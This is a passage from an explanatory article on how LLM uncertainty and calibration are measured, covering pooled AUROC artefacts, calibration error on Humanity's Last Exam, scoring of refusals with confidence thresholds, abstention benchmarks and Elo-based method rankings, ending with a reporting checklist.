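All the methods should score the same answers, and the model under test should have written them. Vashurin and colleagues object to an earlier design in which people graded one model's text and researchers then computed uncertainty from another model's token probabilities, because the second model might never have written that text. Their own benchmark doesn't keep the answers completely fixed, because it used different prompts for verbalised confidence than for the other methods. Asking for the confidence in a follow-up message would avoid this.

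The prompt can also change which method is best. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than perplexity for Llama when the prompt contained no examples (0.760 versus 0.725), but a lower one when it contained five (0.773 versus 0.784). Length-normalised entropy had the lowest AUROC of the five methods compared without examples, at 0.617, but reached 0.759 with five examples. The model, the datasets and the model judge were the same for both prompts.

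Sampling settings vary between papers as well. *The Illusion of Progress* used ten samples at a temperature of 1.0, while Matta and colleagues used 16 at 0.5. If every sample has a different meaning and all count equally, semantic entropy is 2.30 (log 10) with ten samples and 2.77 (log 16) with 16. A lower temperature also makes samples agree more often. A cut-off chosen under one setting therefore can't be reused under the other.

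Compute and model access limit which methods someone can use. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much generation as one answer. For the shortest answers in the table above, the extra samples don't help, since sequence probability has a higher PRR than semantic entropy. For the longest, sampling raises the PRR from 0.26 to between 0.44 and 0.63. But a user whose provider withholds token probabilities can't compute sequence probability. A probe trained on questions from the test dataset also has an advantage over a method that wasn't trained on any. Comparisons also need the same grader, for the reasons given earlier.

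### How pooling tasks misleads

Suppose a benchmark combines two datasets of equal size, and a model gets 90% of the questions right in the easy one and 10% in the hard one. An uncertainty method gives every easy question a score of 0.2 and every hard question 0.8. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones in either dataset, so its AUROC is 0.50 in each. Pooling the datasets gives four kinds of pair:

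| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | Credit per pair (a tie counts as half) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy dataset | Hard dataset | 0.81 | 1 |
| Easy dataset | Easy dataset | 0.09 | 1/2 |
| Hard dataset | Hard dataset | 0.09 | 1/2 |
| Hard dataset | Easy dataset | 0.01 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90, although the method only distinguishes one dataset from the other. This is higher than the pooled AUROC of a useful method that had an AUROC of 0.80 within each dataset and the same range of scores in both. SALT's pooled figures have the same weakness, except that they pool results across long answers rather than datasets.

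Pooling can also make a good method look worse than chance. Suppose the easy dataset calls for longer answers, which raise the scores. Right answers get 0.6 and wrong ones 0.9 in the easy dataset, against 0.1 and 0.4 in the hard one. The method separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each dataset, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.19, because most right answers (0.6) have higher scores than most wrong ones (0.4).

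A pooled figure can be useful. A company whose system receives both kinds of question may want to know that the hard ones need checking, and a single cut-off will work only if the scores are comparable across datasets. But someone choosing a method for one task needs the figure for that task. Vashurin and colleagues fitted and tested their normalised confidences on all the datasets combined, so some of the good calibration may come from telling the tasks apart. Their benchmark also supports testing each dataset separately.

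### Each model is tested on its own mistakes

Models make different numbers of mistakes, which affects most of the metrics used to compare them. If a model always reports 90% confidence, its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever its accuracy. Yet its calibration error is 80 points if it gets 10% of the questions right, 40 points at 50% and zero at 90%.

PR-AUC, another common metric, has a similar problem. It averages the share of real errors among the flagged answers as the cut-off loosens, and for random scores it roughly equals the error rate. On LM-Polygraph's biographies, the best method for claims had a higher AUROC with an English model than with a Russian one (0.74 against 0.67) but a lower PR-AUC (0.46 against 0.80). The Russian model's PR-AUC is higher largely because 58.6% of its claims were wrong, against 20.5% for the English model. The AUROCs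 don't show that the method works better in English either, because the models differed as well as the languages.

AUROC depends on which errors a model makes, though not directly on how many. In the earlier example based on results from Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy had an overall AUROC of 0.84 when a fifth of the errors were self-consistent (repeated in every sample). If a new version of the model corrects three quarters of the other errors and changes little else, the AUROC falls to about 0.72. The new version is better for users, but the lower AUROC makes its errors appear harder to detect.

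One solution is a task on which all the models are about equally accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces one called LifeEval. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. These are four of them:

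| Model | Average true probability of being right | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

The five models sold as reasoning models had an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Differences in accuracy can't explain this gap. In SALT, by contrast, reasoning improved calibration mainly by improving accuracy.

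The paper also measures the slope at which overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A model that always stated the same confidence would have a slope of about 1, because its overconfidence would grow as fast as its accuracy fell. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The average was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Life expectancy is a narrow subject, and the two groups differ in more than reasoning, but the design deserves wider use.

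### Reading the calibration figures for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error for each model. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has 2,500 expert-level questions, either multiple-choice or short-answer. The model answers each question and gives a confidence from 0% to 100%, and o3-mini compares the answer with the reference. The published figure is the RMS calibration error in percentage points.

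The table combines results from that paper with Scale AI's February 2026 figures, as listed in the reference article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is the sum of the other two. It shows the confidence that would produce the same error if the model stated it every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
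| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its accuracy is 43 points higher. The higher accuracy alone could explain the lower calibration error. However, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 do seem to state lower confidence.

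By late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39. It would have the same error if it gave every answer 94% confidence, which is slightly above the equivalent figure for GPT-4o. Comparing the next two models is fairer because their accuracies are almost equal, at 46.5% and 46.4%. Their calibration errors are 20 and 51, so the first must be much less confident on average.

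Lower confidence isn't the same as informative confidence, as Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, showed by testing four OpenAI models on both Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the much easier GSM8K:

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE average confidence | HLE calibration error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K average confidence | GSM8K calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
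| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |

o3 was the best calibrated of the four on the hard test and the worst on the easy one. It simply states lower confidence, which helps when most answers are wrong and hurts when most are right. On the hard test, Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. The GSM8K result also depended on the prompt. When they asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although it didn't give the explanation.

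Han and colleagues also replaced each model's confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. For o3's answers, the random numbers gave an error of 36, barely worse than the 34 from the model's own confidence. At accuracies near 50%, random confidence should give an error of about 29 by the RMS formula. Han and colleagues' baselines are four to six points below the formula's, so their calculation would perhaps give 23 to 25. In November, the leading model's error of 39 was worse than random confidence should give, and the second model's 20 was better. But either model would have had an error below 5 if it had always reported 50%. The leaderboard would be much more informative if it included AUROC.

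The way the questions were chosen also makes overconfidence likely. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a benchmark made of those 200, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, but later models that make the same mistakes will also show some of it.

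Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that an investigation by FutureHouse suggested about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, a finding the benchmark's developers partly replicated. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer counts as overconfident. Scale Labs reports that an updated version, HLE-Rolling, came out in September 2026 after a year of corrections.

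As accuracy rises, calibration error will tend to fall whether or not models get better at identifying their own mistakes. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. A model with that accuracy that gave 90% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, would have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points.

This could also affect safety ratings. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the organisation's Risk Index for frontier models averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. If that test uses the ordinary calibration error, a model could appear safer just because it had learned more about a subject such as physics.

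### Counting refusals

Models sometimes refuse to answer, and studies handle these refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while Matta and colleagues exclude them, along with answers cut off by the token limit. How a study handles refusals can affect its results more than which uncertainty method it uses.

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. An uncertainty method has an AUROC of 0.70 on the 80 answers.

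| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded | 62.5% | 0.70 |
| Counted as wrong, with the highest uncertainty scores | 50% | 0.82 |
| Counted as wrong, with the lowest uncertainty scores | 50% | 0.42 |

The case in the last row could easily happen with semantic entropy. If every sampled answer amounts to "I don't know", the answers all mean the same thing and the entropy is zero.

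Excluding refusals also means that each model is scored on different questions, because a cautious model declines its hardest ones and a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens on them. Comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered avoids this, although those questions may be easier than the full set. In LifeEval, all eleven models answered 751 of the 808 questions.

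Another approach is to give refusals a score of their own. Under ordinary accuracy, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

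*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model should decline to answer.

The threshold can change which model looks best. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions and get 70 right, while another answers 55, gets 45 of them right and declines the rest.

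| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model | Careful model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | −45 |

At a threshold of 0.9, both do worse than a model that declines every question. The table assumes that neither model changes its behaviour in response to the threshold. The prompt should state the threshold so that models can adjust to it. Otherwise, the score partly reflects whether a model's default caution happens to suit the threshold that the researchers chose.

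*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models decline to answer, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were not much better at this, and training models to reason made them worse by 24% on average. A model that declined everything would do well on such questions, so these results are useful only alongside the model's performance on answerable ones.

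*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines right answers, wrong answers and refusals into a single score. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, as with a confidence threshold of 0.5.

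According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models had a positive score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, at least as high as the other 36 models.

Models can reach similar scores in different ways. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs it, attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. A model with 57% accuracy could have an index anywhere from 14, if it never declined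 to answer, to 57, if it declined all the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate is just as incomplete by itself. By June, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Such a small model can probably answer few of the questions correctly, but it can get a very low rate by declining to answer nearly all the others. Later charts from Artificial Analysis show a "Net Score" for version 1.1 of the benchmark, so comparing them with older index values requires care.

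### What a single rating hides

Researchers who test a dozen methods on many datasets and models will want an overall ranking. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, the only earlier work in this field to produce one in a principled way was by Vashurin and colleagues, who averaged each method's rank. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead use Elo ratings, as in chess.

In their version, two methods play a game on one combination of dataset and model, and the one with the better result (usually a higher AUROC) wins. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. After many randomly chosen games the ratings settle. The predicted chance that method A beats method B is:

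1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

Elo ratings can be used to compare methods that were never tested on the same tasks. If method A usually beats method B on trivia, and B usually beats method C on code, A gets a higher rating than C. Average ranks don't allow this comparison, because third place among five methods isn't equivalent to third place among twelve. But comparing A with C this way assumes that a method's strength on trivia carries over to code, which is often false.

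When every method has been tested on every task, the two approaches should give nearly the same order, because a method's average rank is just one plus the average number of methods that beat it. They also share a weakness. Suppose A beats B on two of three tasks. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A is ahead. Now add two more methods, C and D:

| Task | Order from best to worst |
| --- | --- |
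| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |

A's average rank is now 2.00 and B's is still 1.67, so B is ahead, although neither has changed. B would also get the higher Elo rating, because it wins a larger share of its games. Researchers could therefore change the order of the leading methods by adding several weak ones.

Both approaches also leave out the size of a win. An AUROC of 0.801 against 0.800 counts the same as 0.90 against 0.60, even if the first gap is noise. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. If a benchmark has ten trivia datasets and one set of programming problems, its overall rating mostly reflects performance on trivia.

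Ielanskyi and colleagues reduce this last problem by publishing separate ratings for question answering, code, constrained text and other groups, and by rating random scores alongside the methods. A method rated only slightly above random scores is of little use, whatever its rank. For a user with one task, the rating for that task's group is more useful than the overall rating, and the AUROC or PRR on the task itself is more useful still.

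### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares uncertainty methods or models should report:

- the exact models and prompts, the number of samples, the temperature and the grader, with the answers themselves if possible
- what each method needs, including extra generations, token probabilities, activations and graded training answers
- results for each dataset, with any pooled figure as an addition
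- accuracy, the number of wrong answers and average confidence next to every calibration error, along with AUROC
- the same metrics for answer length and for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy
- how many answers were refusals or ran out of tokens, and the results both with and without them
- the cost of a wrong answer, and whether the prompt mentioned it
- the results behind any average rank or rating, with margins of error
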